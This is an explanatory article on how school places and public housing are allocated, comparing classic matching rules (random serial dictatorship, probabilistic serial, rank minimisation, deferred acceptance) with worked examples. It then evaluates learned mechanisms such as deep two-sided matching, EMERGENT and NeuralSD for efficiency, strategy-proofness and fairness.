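# Learned Allocation Mechanisms for School Places and Public Housing: Interpretability, Fairness and Oversight

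## How school places and public homes are assigned without machine learning

School authorities and housing agencies assign places and homes that they cannot sell to the highest bidder. A popular school has more applicants than seats, and a housing authority has more families on its list than empty apartments. Most authorities decide who gets what with a matching mechanism, a rule that turns people's reported rankings, and any priorities they hold, into an assignment or a lottery over assignments. Economists have studied such rules since the early 1960s. More recently, researchers have begun to train neural networks to make the assignments, and some housing agencies use predictive scores to decide whom they serve first. The goals of these learned systems and most of their vocabulary come from the older rules, which researchers also use as the benchmark for evaluating them.

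*The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that New York City's eighth graders choose among 700 programmes in 400 high schools. Of the roughly 68,000 who applied in the last completed round, 58 per cent got an offer from their first choice and 82 per cent from one of their top three.

A family's ranking is its list of options from best to worst. A school's capacity is the number of seats it can fill. Priorities determine who has the stronger claim to a seat, and they differ from school to school. Some New York schools favour children who live in their zone, while nearly 130 programmes sort applicants into groups by their grades. Where priorities leave ties, a lottery usually breaks them. Budish, Che and colleagues (2010), in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, give the standard reason for lotteries. Nobody can divide a school seat or compensate the losers with money, so any final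 assignment will look unfair to someone, and an equal chance beforehand makes that easier to accept. They add that first come, first served often amounts to a lottery.

### Four rules on one small example

Suppose three families want three places, A, B and C, with one seat each. The rankings come from Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2018), in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*:

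- Family 1: A, then C, then B
- Family 2: A, then B, then C
- Family 3: B, then A, then C

Under random serial dictatorship (RSD), the authority puts the families in random order, and each in turn takes the place it prefers among those still free. Three families can be ordered in six ways. In the three orders that put Family 2 before Family 1, Family 2 gets A, Family 3 gets B and Family 1 gets C. In the order 1, 2, 3, Family 1 gets A, Family 2 gets B and Family 3 gets C. In the other two orders, Family 1 gets A, Family 3 gets B and Family 2 gets C. So Family 1 gets A or C with equal probability, Family 2 gets A half the time, B one time in six and C one time in three, and Family 3 gets B five times in six.

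*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) introduced probabilistic serial (PS), which gives each family shares of probability. Each place is treated as a cake, and all families eat at the same speed, each from its favourite remaining cake. The share of a cake that a family eats is its chance of getting that place. Families 1 and 2 start on A and finish it at time 1/2, with half each, by which time Family 3 has eaten half of B. Family 1 then moves to C, and Family 2 joins Family 3 at B, where the remaining half lasts until time 3/4. All three then finish C together. Family 1 ends with 1/2 of A and 1/2 of C, as under RSD; Family 2 has 1/2 of A, 1/4 of B and 1/4 of C; and Family 3 has 3/4 of B and 1/4 of C.

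Homes cannot be divided, so the authority has to turn the shares into a lottery over whole assignments. Birkhoff and von Neumann showed that any table of shares whose rows and columns each add up to one is a weighted mix of such assignments, and the authority can draw one using the weights as odds. In the example, PS draws from the same three assignments as RSD, with slightly different odds. Real school systems add quotas. Some New York schools had to take 16 per cent of their students from above grade level in English, 68 per cent from those at grade level and 16 per cent from below. Budish and colleagues proved that shares can still be turned into a lottery under such limits if the limits can be split into two groups and, within each group, any two limits apply to sets that are either nested or separate.

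Under rank minimisation (RM), the authority picks the assignment with the lowest total rank, counting 1 for each person who gets their first choice, 2 for each who gets their second, and so on. Here the lowest total is 4, with Family 2 getting A, Family 3 getting B and Family 1 getting C. Chance is involved only if several assignments tie for the lowest total.

Deferred acceptance (DA) also needs priorities. Suppose A ranks the families 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. C's ranking does not affect the result. Families 1 and 2 apply to A, which provisionally holds Family 1 and rejects Family 2. Family 2 then applies to B, which releases Family 3 because Family 2 has higher priority there. Family 3 applies to A and displaces Family 1, which goes to C. No family has another application to make, so the provisional places become final, and every family gets its second choice.

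| Mechanism | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Expected total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/6, C 1/3 | B 5/6, C 1/6 | 4.67 |
| PS | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/4, C 1/4 | B 3/4, C 1/4 | 4.75 |
| RM | C | A | B | 4 |
| DA | C | B | A | 6 |

DA does badly here because the priorities at A and B conflict with what Families 2 and 3 want. If A, B and C all ranked families by the same lottery numbers, DA would give the same outcome as RSD.

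### What each rule guarantees

A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by reporting a false ranking, whatever others report. RSD is strategy-proof because a family's ranking has no effect on which places are left when its turn comes, and a truthful ranking then gets it its favourite of those places. DA is also strategy-proof for the families, though the proof is longer.

Under the other two rules, a family can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, as the example shows. Under RM, Family 1 gets C if it tells the truth. If it reports A, B, C instead, two assignments tie at a total of 5, one giving it A and the other C. If the authority draws between them, Family 1 has an even chance of getting A, its first choice, and otherwise still gets C, its second, given what the others reported. Under PS, whether misreporting helps depends on how much the family values each option.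 If Family 3 claims to like A best, its chance of getting C, its last choice, drops from 1/4 to 1/6, but its chance of getting B also drops, from 3/4 to 1/2. A family that values B at 10, A at 9 and C at nothing gains by this (8 against 7.5 in expectation), while one that cares only about B loses.

A real family may find it hard to spot such a misreport. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) calls a manipulation obvious if it improves either the best or the worst result a person could get, across everything the others might report, and proves that RM has no obvious manipulations. Family 1's best case is A and its worst case is B whether it lies or not, so only someone who knew the other rankings would see the gain from lying. The proof counts every tied assignment as possible, so it suits an authority that breaks ties at random but may not hold for one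 that uses a fixed rule. Parents also share information, which may help them find manipulations that are not obvious. The Boston mechanism, an older school assignment rule that makes each round's acceptances final at once, does have obvious manipulations by Troyan's definition, and families exploit it.

Another guarantee, stability, depends on priorities. A family has justified envy if it prefers a place held by someone with lower priority for it. A place is wasted if it stays free although some family would prefer it to what it received. An assignment is stable if it has neither justified envy nor waste and no family gets a place it would rather refuse. DA always produces a stable assignment, but it can leave families with places they would rather swap. In the table, Families 2 and 3 would both gain by swapping, since each holds the other's first choice. RM makes this swap, but it creates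 justified envy because Family 2 then holds a place at A, where Family 1 has higher priority.

An assignment is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A stricter test applies to lotteries. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every person and every k, the chance of getting one of that person's top k options is at least as high, and for somebody it is higher. A mechanism is ordinally efficient if no other lottery dominates the one it produces. RSD fails this test even though each of its final assignments is Pareto efficient, and the smallest example has four families. *Random Assignment* (Chen and de Raaij, 2026) uses two families who rank A, B, C, D and two who rank B, A, C, D. Under RSD, each family gets its first choice with probability 5/12 and its second with probability 1/12. The first pair therefore sometimes get B, which the second pair rank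 first, and the second pair sometimes get A, which the first pair rank first. If the pairs traded these chances, every family would get its first choice with probability 1/2, and its chances of getting its third or fourth choice would stay the same. PS, which is always ordinally efficient, produces this lottery.

Rank efficiency is stricter still. Featherstone (2011) defines it by tallying how many people get their first choice, their second choice and so on. An assignment is rank efficient if no other feasible assignment has a tally that dominates its own. School districts like to publish this tally, and Teach for America, which places teachers in American schools, has used a rule that optimises it. RM is always rank efficient, but Featherstone proved that no rank-efficient mechanism can be strategy-proof.

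### The impossibility result

Each of the four rules gives something up, and for lotteries over places this is no accident. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no mechanism can have all three of the following properties, which Shende and Purohit (2020), in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, define as follows:

- strategy-proofness, in the strong sense that the honest lottery is at least as good as any lottery a misreport could bring, whatever values a person attaches to the options in their ranking;
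- ordinal efficiency;
- equal treatment of equals, meaning that two people who submit the same ranking face the same chances.

The theorem applies only when there are at least four people. With three, RSD satisfies all the conditions, so the small example above could not show the conflict. With four or more, RSD satisfies the first and third properties, and PS satisfies the second and third. A fixed queue, where the same person always picks first, satisfies the first and second but treats equals as unequally as possible.

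Equal treatment is a weak requirement. Envy-freeness is stronger, requiring that each person find their own lottery at least as good as anyone else's. Shende and Purohit show that a strategy-proof and envy-free mechanism cannot guarantee everyone their first choice, even when all the first choices are different. One rule that is both strategy-proof and envy-free ignores the rankings and gives everyone an equal chance of everything.

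The theorem shows that no rule can have all three properties in full, but it doesn't establish how much of one an authority must give up to get some of another. A rule may exist that is almost impossible to manipulate and still recovers most of the efficiency that RSD loses, and researchers hope to find one with machine learning. Some hand-written rules already offer a compromise. Mennle and Seuken (2014) compared DA, the Boston mechanism and an adaptive version of the Boston mechanism, and found that student welfare was highest under Boston, lowest under DA and in between under the adaptive version. In separate work, they found the reverse order when they ranked the same rules by how well each rewards honesty.

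Echenique and Pereyra (2026), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, study a version of DA in which every school draws its own lottery. Provided that schools are neither open to all nor closed to all, this version is the authority's best choice only if the authority does not care how students rank the schools they get. If it does care, it can tilt priorities somewhat towards students who rank a school highly without giving anyone a reason to lie about their preferences.

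Choosing between RSD and PS makes very little difference in a big city. Chen and de Raaij report a test of both rules on the preferences of 8,255 New York students, in which almost the same numbers got their first, second and later choices under each. In theory, too, the two rules converge as the number of seats at each school grows. Hosseini and colleagues point out that this convergence does not carry over to problems with one copy of each object, and a housing authority with a handful of dissimilar vacancies is closer to that case than a school district is.

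The gap between DA and RM is much larger. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, ran several rules on the lists of 10,131 students who applied to 244 secondary schools in Budapest in 2015. Among students who got a place, the average rank was 2.1 under DA and 1.48 under RM. The worst-placed student got their thirteenth choice under DA and about their sixth under RM. But RM left 46 per cent of students with justified envy, while DA left none.

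The paper's title attributes this gap to strategy-proofness, but part of it arises because RM also ignores the schools' priorities. Top trading cycles, a third rule in the same comparison, helps to separate the two effects. It lets students in effect exchange their priorities around closed loops, and it is strategy-proof but not stable. Its average rank was 1.9, so giving up stability alone improved the average rank by about 0.2, and giving up strategy-proofness as well improved it by another 0.4. The students' lists were short (four schools on average), and the study treated them as truthful because Hungary uses DA. The results hardly changed when RM was rerun with between 20 and 80 per cent of those who stood to gain from lying doing so. This is encouraging for a learned mechanism, but RM is a hard benchmark to beat because it takes only a few lines of standard optimisation and needs no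 training data.

### Public housing: a queue instead of a single round

School places mostly become available all at once, once a year. A home becomes available when a tenant leaves, and the housing authority has to offer it to somebody without knowing what will fall vacant next month. In the United States, at least 1.6 million households were on public housing waitlists in 2012, while somewhat more than a million lived in public housing.

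*Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2019) studies public housing allocation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 2010 and 2014. The city's housing authority had about 2,450 apartments, half for families and half for elderly or disabled people. The study focuses on 1,726 applicants for family apartments with two or three bedrooms, about five for each of the 327 vacancies.

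An applicant chose up to three developments and joined the list for each. As the applicant neared the top of a list, the authority sent a letter giving their position on each list and asking them to make a final choice of one development. The authority then made a single offer. Anyone who refused it came off the list and could not reapply for a year. Average waits for those who got a home ranged from 1.58 years at one development to 3.75 years at another, and tended to be longer at smaller developments.

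A family may like one building best but ask for another because its waiting list is shorter. Waldinger found that applicants do respond to waiting times in this way. Among people with the same initial choices, those whose letter gave a worse position on one development's list were less likely to pick it. The choices on file at a housing authority therefore reflect both which buildings applicants like and how long they are willing to wait, and anyone who treats them as a plain order of preference, whether to test a mechanism or to train one, will misread them.

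New York City lets applicants wait for a development they have chosen, while Miami offers the next vacancy anywhere and removes those who decline from the list. Miami's stricter rule can direct homes towards people in greater need, because applicants who already have tolerable housing are more likely to refuse a poor match. *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* (Arnosti and Shi, 2017) shows that when many applicants have low need, an authority cannot improve matches without housing fewer of the neediest. In Waldinger's simulations for Cambridge, removing choice lowers the average income of new tenants from $18,252 to $16,903, but it also lowers the share living in their first-choice development from 52 to 8 per cent. *Targeting In-Kind Transfers through Market Design* (Waldinger, 2021), the journal version of the study, estimates the loss in tenant welfare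 at more than 30 per cent and concludes that only a strong preference for redistribution could justify it.

Housing authorities disagree about who should get priority. Seattle puts households below 30 per cent of the area's median income first, and several other authorities favour people with severe rent burdens or at risk of displacement, whereas New York and Los Angeles give priority to households that are working or better off. Cambridge gave equal priority to every applicant with a family member who lived or worked in the city, and the rest had practically no chance. In Waldinger's simulations, giving poorer applicants higher priority changed who got a home and did little to worsen the match between applicants and homes, so long as nobody adjusted their income to qualify. However, income and other recorded traits are imperfect measures of need, and a priority rule based on a weak measure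 can shut out many of the people it was meant to help.

### Where a trained model can enter

That weakness is one reason an agency might want a model that predicts need. The model uses what the agency knows about each applicant to compute a learned priority score, and an ordinary queue or DA uses the resulting order to make the assignment. The impossibility result instead motivates a learned mechanism, in which a trained model replaces RSD or DA and produces the assignment from the rankings. These two uses of machine learning raise different problems.

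A learned score can harm a family even when the assignment rule stays the same. In the DA example, suppose that a model rescored the applicants for A and moved Family 1 above Family 3, changing nothing else. Family 1 would now keep A, Family 2 would still end up with B, and Family 3 would drop from its second choice to C, its last. DA would still be strategy-proof and would produce no justified envy under the new priorities. Both guarantees take the priorities as given, so they hold even if the model scored the families wrongly. When the mechanism itself is learned, by contrast, training alone does not provide the guarantees that come with RSD or DA, so its designers have to build them in or test for them.

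Some housing agencies appear to use learned priority scores, but no school district or housing authority appears to assign places by a learned mechanism. Even PS, which involves no learning and is now 25 years old, has remained in the literature, while RSD is used in practice, as Chen and de Raaij note. Not every priority score comes from a trained model. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) discusses an assessment tool for directing homelessness-prevention money to the households most at risk in the San Francisco Bay Area. The nonprofit All Home convened a working group in 2021 to develop it. A committee can choose the weights in such a tool, or a model can fit them to past cases, and applicants who receive a score cannot tell which method was used.

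## Learned mechanisms that accept some manipulation for better matches

Hand-written rules such as PS and RM allow a fixed amount of manipulation in return for better matches than RSD provides. Researchers hope that neural networks will let them choose the amount. A 2021 design matters mainly because it introduced a way of penalising a network for every lie that would benefit an applicant. EMERGENT, from 2025, has no such penalty and relies on randomness to make lying unattractive. The paper lists school choice and public housing among the intended uses.

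### A network that outputs match probabilities

Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, applied deep learning to markets in which both sides have preferences and can misreport them. They write about workers and firms, and mention high-school matching as an application. In school matching, however, the conflict they explore between stability and strategy-proofness arises only if schools can misreport too. Where an authority sets the priorities itself, only families can misreport, and DA is both stable and strategy-proof for them.

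Each ranking enters the network as a row of evenly spaced numbers, with zero for staying unmatched. If a worker prefers firm 1, then firm 2, and would rather stay unmatched than join firm 3, the row is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). With four workers and four firms, the input is a list of 32 such numbers. The even spacing encodes only the order, and the training does not assume that people's real values are evenly spaced.

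The numbers pass through four hidden layers of 256 units, and the network produces two tables of scores with a cell for each worker-firm pair. A fixed mask sets a score to zero if either side would rather stay unmatched. The mechanism scales the scores so that each worker's add up to one in the first table and each firm's add up to one in the second, counting "unmatched" as one of the options. For each pair it then takes the smaller of the two scaled scores as the chance of a match, so 0.6 in one table and 0.4 in the other give 0.4. Nobody's chances can add up to more than one, and any remainder is the chance of staying unmatched. An authority could turn the resulting table of chances into a lottery over whole matchings, as it could with the shares from PS.

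### Penalties for envy and for profitable lies

Training adjusts the network to minimize a loss, a single number that measures the network's shortcomings. Ravindranath and colleagues use a loss with two parts.

One part measures instability. For a given worker and firm, it multiplies the worker's expected shortfall by the firm's. The worker's expected shortfall is how far, on average, their actual partner ranks below this firm, counting cases where the partner doesn't rank below it as zero. The firm's is defined the same way relative to this worker. Suppose that half the time the worker gets a firm one step below this one, and half the time the firm gets a worker one step below this one. With four on each side, a step is worth 1/4, so each shortfall is 1/8 and their product, the violation, is 1/64. If either shortfall is zero, the violation is zero, which matches the definition of justified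 envy.

The other part is the stochastic-dominance violation, which the researchers call regret. With everyone else's reports fixed, it is the most that any misreport could raise a person's chance of getting one of their true top k options, for any k, compared with reporting honestly. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the strong sense exactly when this number is zero for every person and every possible set of rankings. Ravindranath and colleagues also prove that it equals the most that anyone with that ranking could gain in expected utility, on a scale where the best option is worth at most 1 and staying unmatched is worth 0. If the violation is 0.05, lying can therefore raise the person's expected utility by at most 0.05 on that scale, whatever values they place on the options.

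The network minimises

λ × (stability violation) + (1 − λ) × (stochastic-dominance violation),

both averaged over the training data. The researchers set λ anywhere between 0 and 1 and train a separate network for each setting.

Computing the second part means finding each participant's best lie, which is the step that takes the most computation. With four firms and the option of staying unmatched, a worker can submit any of 120 rankings. For each training example, the program tries all of them for each of the eight participants, keeps the one that benefits the participant most, and adjusts the network to reduce that benefit. A different lie may work better against the adjusted network, so the search starts again with the next batch. A full run used 50,000 batches of 1,024 random sets of rankings and took 4.6 hours on a single graphics processor, according to the first version of Ravindranath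 and colleagues' paper. With ten firms, each worker would have almost 40 million possible rankings. The researchers suggest capping the length of the lists or searching over a smoothed version of the rankings, but all their experiments use four workers and four firms.

### Results against mixtures of older rules

The obvious comparison for a network that compromises between two rules is a mixture that needs no training, which runs one rule with some probability and the other the rest of the time. Ravindranath and colleagues compared their networks with all such mixtures of DA, top trading cycles and RSD, on 204,800 new sets of rankings. In one setting, every ranking was random and independent. In three others, each participant had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance, respectively, of adopting a ranking shared by their side of the market.

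With λ at zero, the network learned a rule much like RSD, with almost no reward for lying and poor stability, and with λ near one it learned something close to DA. For intermediate values it did better than every mixture. The learned rules were almost as stable as DA and much harder to manipulate when preferences were mostly independent. When preferences were highly correlated, the rules were almost as strategy-proof as RSD and much more stable. Correlation also reduced the scope for manipulation under both DA and the learned rules.

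Some of the lead over RSD may come from the mask. In a two-sided market, RSD can pair people with partners they would refuse, which the researchers count as part of its instability. The mask prevents the network from making such pairings. At low values of λ, however, the learned rules gave participants less welfare than RSD did. The researchers describe some of their rules as "provably" almost as stable as DA or almost as strategy-proof as RSD, which is too strong. They computed each violation exactly, but the results are averages over random rankings, and the average can be low even if somebody gains a lot by lying in a few cases. They did not test the rules on real preferences because they could not find a suitable public dataset.

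### EMERGENT builds a matching pair by pair

Ravindranath and colleagues ended by asking whether their approach could explore the trade-off between strategy-proofness and efficiency. Tasnim, Acar and Ghebreab (2025) studied that trade-off in *EMERGENT* with a different kind of model. Their setting is closer to a school lottery. Each of n people ranks all n items and receives exactly one. Only the people have preferences, and there are no priorities.

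Their model is a generative flow network, which here builds a matching one pair at a time and learns to produce each possible matching with a probability proportional to its reward. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each place, with every cell undecided. Given the table and the rankings, it assigns a probability to each undecided pair. The program draws one pair at random with those probabilities, records it as a match, and closes the rest of that row and column. After n draws, everyone has exactly one place.

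The name comes from a picture of water. A flow enters at the empty table and divides at each step in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the amount that arrives at each finished matching equals that matching's reward, the model samples in proportion to reward, as intended. To get there, the model also estimates the total flow F(s) through each partial matching s, and training pushes it towards the balance condition

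F(s) × P(s → s′) = F(s′) × B(s′ → s),

where P is the model's probability of moving from s to the next partial matching s′, and B is the share of the flow at s′ that came from s. EMERGENT uses a variant that also credits partial matchings for the ranks they have achieved so far, so that the model gets feedback before the last pair is in place. The reward depends only on those ranks, and nothing in the training refers to lying.

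A parameter called temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours good matchings. If the reward of a matching is exp(−total rank/T), a low T concentrates the draws on the matchings with the lowest totals, and in the limit the model becomes RM with random ties. A high T spreads the draws evenly, until the rankings no longer matter. For the three families of the first example in the previous section, exact sampling gives these chances:

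| Assignment | Total rank | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | Reward 1/(1 + total rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1: C, Family 2: A, Family 3: B | 4 | 85.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Family 1: A, Family 2: C, Family 3: B | 5 | 11.5% | 21.6% | 18.8% |
| Family 1: A, Family 2: B, Family 3: C | 6 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 16.1% |
| Family 1: C, Family 2: B, Family 3: A | 6 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 16.1% |
| Family 1: B, Family 2: A, Family 3: C | 7 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
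| Family 1: B, Family 2: C, Family 3: A | 8 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 12.5% |

In each of the last three assignments, some families would prefer to swap their assigned places with each other. At T = 1 the model draws one of these assignments about 12 per cent of the time, while RSD and RM never do. Because there are no priorities, the only reason an authority using this sampler could give those families is that the draw came out that way.

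The last column is there because Tasnim and colleagues describe the reward in two ways. They use the exponential form with temperature to explain generative flow networks, but they define EMERGENT with a reward of 1/(1 + total rank), which is much flatter. With three people and uniform preferences, sampling in exact proportion to the flat reward gives an average rank of about 1.90, compared with 2 for a blind draw and 1.44 for RSD. Since they report better average ranks than RSD's, their results presumably come from the exponential form, or from a model that does not sample in proportion to the stated reward.

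### What a lie is worth

Tasnim and colleagues measure manipulation by the incentive ratio. A person's ratio is the highest utility they can get by misreporting, divided by the utility they get by telling the truth, with everyone else's reports held fixed. A ratio of 1 means the person gains nothing by lying. A mechanism's ratio is the average over everyone.

Suppose three families rank three places in the order a, b, c, and each values a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0. Every assignment then has a total rank of 6, so RM with random ties gives each family an equal chance of each place, for an expected utility of (10 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6.33. Now suppose one family reports b first and a second. The total reported rank is 5 if that family gets b, 6 if it gets c and 7 if it gets a. RM picks the lowest total, so the family is certain to get b and its utility rises to 9. Its incentive ratio is 9/6.33, or 1.42.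 The two truthful families share a and c, and each drops from 6.33 to 5, so the misreporting family's entire gain comes from them.

To do this, the liar only needs to know that both of the others put a first. Mayesha Tasnim, the lead author of the EMERGENT paper, found the same weakness in RM in her doctoral thesis, *One-sided matching under strategic reporting* (2026), which uses school choice in Amsterdam as its motivating case. A misreporting strategy there requires knowing only which schools are popular first choices.

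Under RSD the same lie lowers the family's utility to 6, because it gets b when it is first or second in the order and c when it is last. A sampler with the exponential reward falls between RSD and RM. At T = 1, the family that puts b first gets b with probability 0.67, a with probability 0.09 and c otherwise, for a utility of 6.89. Its incentive ratio is 1.09, so randomness has removed most of the gain from lying.

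An exact sampler is not strategy-proof at any finite temperature. The lie raises the family's chance of getting one of its top two places from 2/3 to (1 + z²)/(1 + z + z²), where z = exp(−1/T) lies between 0 and 1. The increase is (1 − z)²/[3(1 + z + z²)], which is always positive, so a family that values a and b almost equally always gains from the lie. The family in the example gains only at temperatures below about 3.1. Above that, the model hardly distinguishes between good and bad matchings. RSD is also random, but its randomness is not what makes it strategy-proof.

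The incentive ratio also depends on the utilities, unlike the stochastic-dominance violation. Adding 10 to the value of every place lowers the ratio under RM from 1.42 to 1.16, although the family's ranking and its gain from lying stay the same. If the three places are worth 3, 2 and 1, the family gains nothing from the lie, and the ratio for that lie is exactly 1. The stochastic-dominance violation under RM is 1/3 in all these cases. Tasnim and colleagues do not state which utilities they used, so their ratios are hard to compare with those from other studies.

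### The tests of EMERGENT

The researchers used markets of three to seven people with uniform preferences. They trained on 4,000 sets of rankings for the two smallest sizes and 10,000 for the others, and compared EMERGENT with RSD, PS and RM at sizes three, five and seven. At all three sizes, EMERGENT had a better average rank than RSD and a lower incentive ratio than PS or RM. RM had the best average rank and RSD the lowest incentive ratio, as theory predicts. Lowering the temperature improved the ranks but made manipulation more profitable, so a designer can use this parameter to trade better ranks against resistance to manipulation. At sizes five and seven, there were too many possible lies to test, so the researchers tested a sample for some of the people, which can miss the most profitable lies.

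Tasnim and colleagues report that EMERGENT's average rank was nearly equal to PS's and significantly better than RSD's. This seems odd, because PS and RSD are almost level with three people and uniform preferences. Across every possible set of rankings, the average rank is 1.449 for PS and 1.444 for RSD, so PS is slightly worse. Tasnim and colleagues may have turned the PS shares into assignments by some method other than a fair lottery, such as picking the most likely assignment. If so, the comparison at that size was not with PS as Bogomolnaia and Moulin defined it.

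They also tested whether a model trained on three people can handle larger markets, by comparing it with models trained at each size. They write in the results that the gap in average rank shrinks as the market grows, but in the discussion that it widens. Even if it does shrink, this is weak evidence that the small model has learned something general, because the large models may be doing badly. With three people there are only 36 different sets of rankings, if those that differ only in the names of the places count as one, and the model can see them all. With five there are 207 million, and the larger model saw at most 10,000 of them. Tasnim and colleagues themselves suggest that poor coverage holds the larger models back.

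### Would a coin toss do as well?

To summarise the trade-off in one number, Tasnim and colleagues rescale both measures so that RSD and RM mark the ends. Efficiency, which they define as 1 divided by the average rank, is 0 for RSD and 1 for RM. Manipulability is also 0 for RSD and 1 for RM. An ideal mechanism would have efficiency 1 and manipulability 0, and the score is the straight-line distance from that point:

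score = √[(efficiency − 1)² + manipulability²].

EMERGENT had the lowest, and therefore best, score of the four mechanisms at sizes three and five, but not at seven. In the discussion, the researchers call it the best of all the methods tested without mentioning the exception at size seven.

RSD and RM both score 1, whatever the data, because the scale defines them that way. Suppose an authority tosses a fair coin after families have submitted their rankings, and runs RSD on heads and RM on tails. If both measures mix in proportion, the coin toss has efficiency 1/2 and manipulability 1/2, so it scores √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. It needs no training or data and is easy to understand. A learned mechanism should therefore score below 0.71 before anyone credits it with a better trade-off. Even that target may be too lenient, because a family must choose its lie before the toss, and a lie that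 helps it under RM can hurt it under RSD. In the example with three families, the gain from lying under the coin toss is 44 per cent of the gain under RM, rather than 50 per cent.

Ravindranath and colleagues held their networks to this standard in 2021. Tasnim and colleagues did not include a mixture among their baselines. EMERGENT came first among four mechanisms, but two of those score 1 by definition, and the result does not show whether EMERGENT would beat a mixture. Exact calculations for markets of three give reason to doubt that it would. The table lists the average rank under uniform preferences and the value of the lie in the example, where honesty is worth 6.33.

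| Mechanism | Average rank, uniform preferences | Utility from putting b first | Incentive ratio | Stochastic-dominance violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 1.44 | 6.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact sampler, T = 1 | 1.51 | 6.89 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss between RSD and RM | 1.40 | 7.50 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| Exact sampler, T = 0.5 | 1.40 | 7.96 | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| RM | 1.36 | 9.00 | 1.42 | 0.33 |

At T = 1 the sampler is worse than RSD on both measures. It needs a lower temperature to be useful, but at T = 0.5, where its average rank matches that of the coin toss, the liar gains more than under the coin toss. This is only one lie in one situation, and a trained model may not sample exactly as its reward prescribes, so EMERGENT could still do better on average. The situation is plausible, though. Uniform preferences produce three identical rankings only once in 36 draws, but real families tend to agree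 about which schools are good.

The table also shows that at size three, RM improves on RSD by only 0.083 of a rank per person, so an error of a hundredth of a rank in either direction moves the efficiency part of the score by about 0.12. With 400 test cases, a narrow win on the combined score would be weak evidence that one mechanism is better.

### What its authors concede

Tasnim and colleagues acknowledge most of their method's limits. They have no theoretical bound on how much anyone can gain by lying. They tested only uniform preferences and would like to see results on real ones. They call markets much larger than seven an open challenge because of the computation required and training stability, although they suggest in their impact statement that the method could be applied to larger real markets. They did not examine stability or envy-freeness. They expect the lack of interpretability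 to limit real use and warn policymakers that a learned random policy may behave unpredictably.

The model also requires complete rankings, while the students in Budapest listed four schools on average. A district would have to add priorities and multiple seats per school, since the model includes neither. The model also needs everyone's ranking at once, which does not suit a housing waitlist.

Tasnim's thesis extends the work to Deep Q-Networks, which learn by trial and error how much each next step is worth. According to the abstract of *One-sided matching under strategic reporting*, both kinds of model reach trade-offs "unavailable to classical mechanisms". The University of Amsterdam's press article on the thesis, *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026), says more cautiously that learned methods can "sometimes" make better matches while resisting manipulation better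 than established ones. It also says that the research does not point to any one simple replacement for Amsterdam's RSD, and that the city should test what happens under any new rule when many families change their lists at once. The incentive ratio does not cover this case because it accounts for only one person lying at a time.

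## Learned mechanisms that are strategy-proof by construction

With the networks in the previous section, a person might still gain by lying, so the designers had to measure how much. A designer can avoid this by letting the model control only things that a person's own report cannot change. The mechanism can then be strategy-proof regardless of how the training turns out.

Narasimhan and Parkes (2016), in *A General Statistical Framework for Designing Strategy-proof Assignment Mechanisms*, set out the standard condition for assigning single items without money. Each person receives their favourite option from a menu that may depend on other people's reports but not on their own. Lying cannot add options to the menu, so it cannot get the person a better one. The menus must also ensure that no two people receive the same item. Under RSD, a family's menu is whatever is still free at its turn.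 Under DA, a student's menu is the set of schools that would keep the student if the student applied.

Designs differ in which part of the mechanism they optimise. Shi, in *Optimal Priority-Based Allocation Mechanisms*, optimises the priorities and quotas that go into rules such as DA and top trading cycles. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* builds a data-driven matching algorithm into a priority mechanism. This lets the planner secure a minimum level of average welfare, as the planner measures it, while people still have no reason to lie about their preferences.

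*Priority Blockers* (2026) proves that if a strategy-proof mechanism wastes no places and never gives students a school they would refuse, no other strategy-proof mechanism can do at least as well for every student in every case and better for some. DA and a queue with a fixed order both meet these conditions. A learned mechanism that stays strategy-proof can therefore improve on either of them for some students only by making others worse off in at least some cases.

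### NeuralSD: an order computed from public attributes

*Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) starts from a serial dictatorship, which is RSD with a chosen order instead of a random one. Its system, NeuralSD, uses a neural network to compute the order from public attributes such as gender or socioeconomic status, and people then choose in that order. People's rankings don't affect the order, so the mechanism is strategy-proof whatever the network's weights are.

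The setting is again two-sided. Workers and firms both take turns, and each picks its favourite unmatched partner or stays single. A school authority would more likely give turns only to families.

NeuralSD learns from examples, an approach that Narasimhan, Agarwal and Parkes (2016) proposed earlier in *Automated Mechanism Design without Money via Machine Learning*. The authority supplies past cases with the assignments it considers right, so it does not have to define a good assignment. The network is trained to find an order that reproduces those assignments. It compares each participant's attributes with everyone else's and gives each participant a score. It can handle any number of participants.

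Training requires knowing how a small change in a score would affect the assignment, but small changes usually have no effect. The order stays the same until one score overtakes another, and then the assignment changes abruptly. Maruo and colleagues therefore rewrite the procedure as operations on tables of zeros and ones. One table shows who chooses at each turn, and the others hold the rankings. At each turn, the program looks up that person's ranking, finds the best remaining option and erases the matched pair from the tables. With zeros and ones, this gives exactly the same result as an ordinary serial dictatorship, but it also works with fractions.

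A function called SoftSort supplies the fractions. If two people have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, an ordinary sort gives the first turn entirely to the higher scorer. SoftSort with a temperature of 0.1 gives 73 per cent of that turn to the higher scorer and 27 per cent to the other, so a small change in either score changes the split slightly. The program can then adjust the scores to bring the fractional matching closer to the example. After training, NeuralSD uses an ordinary sort.

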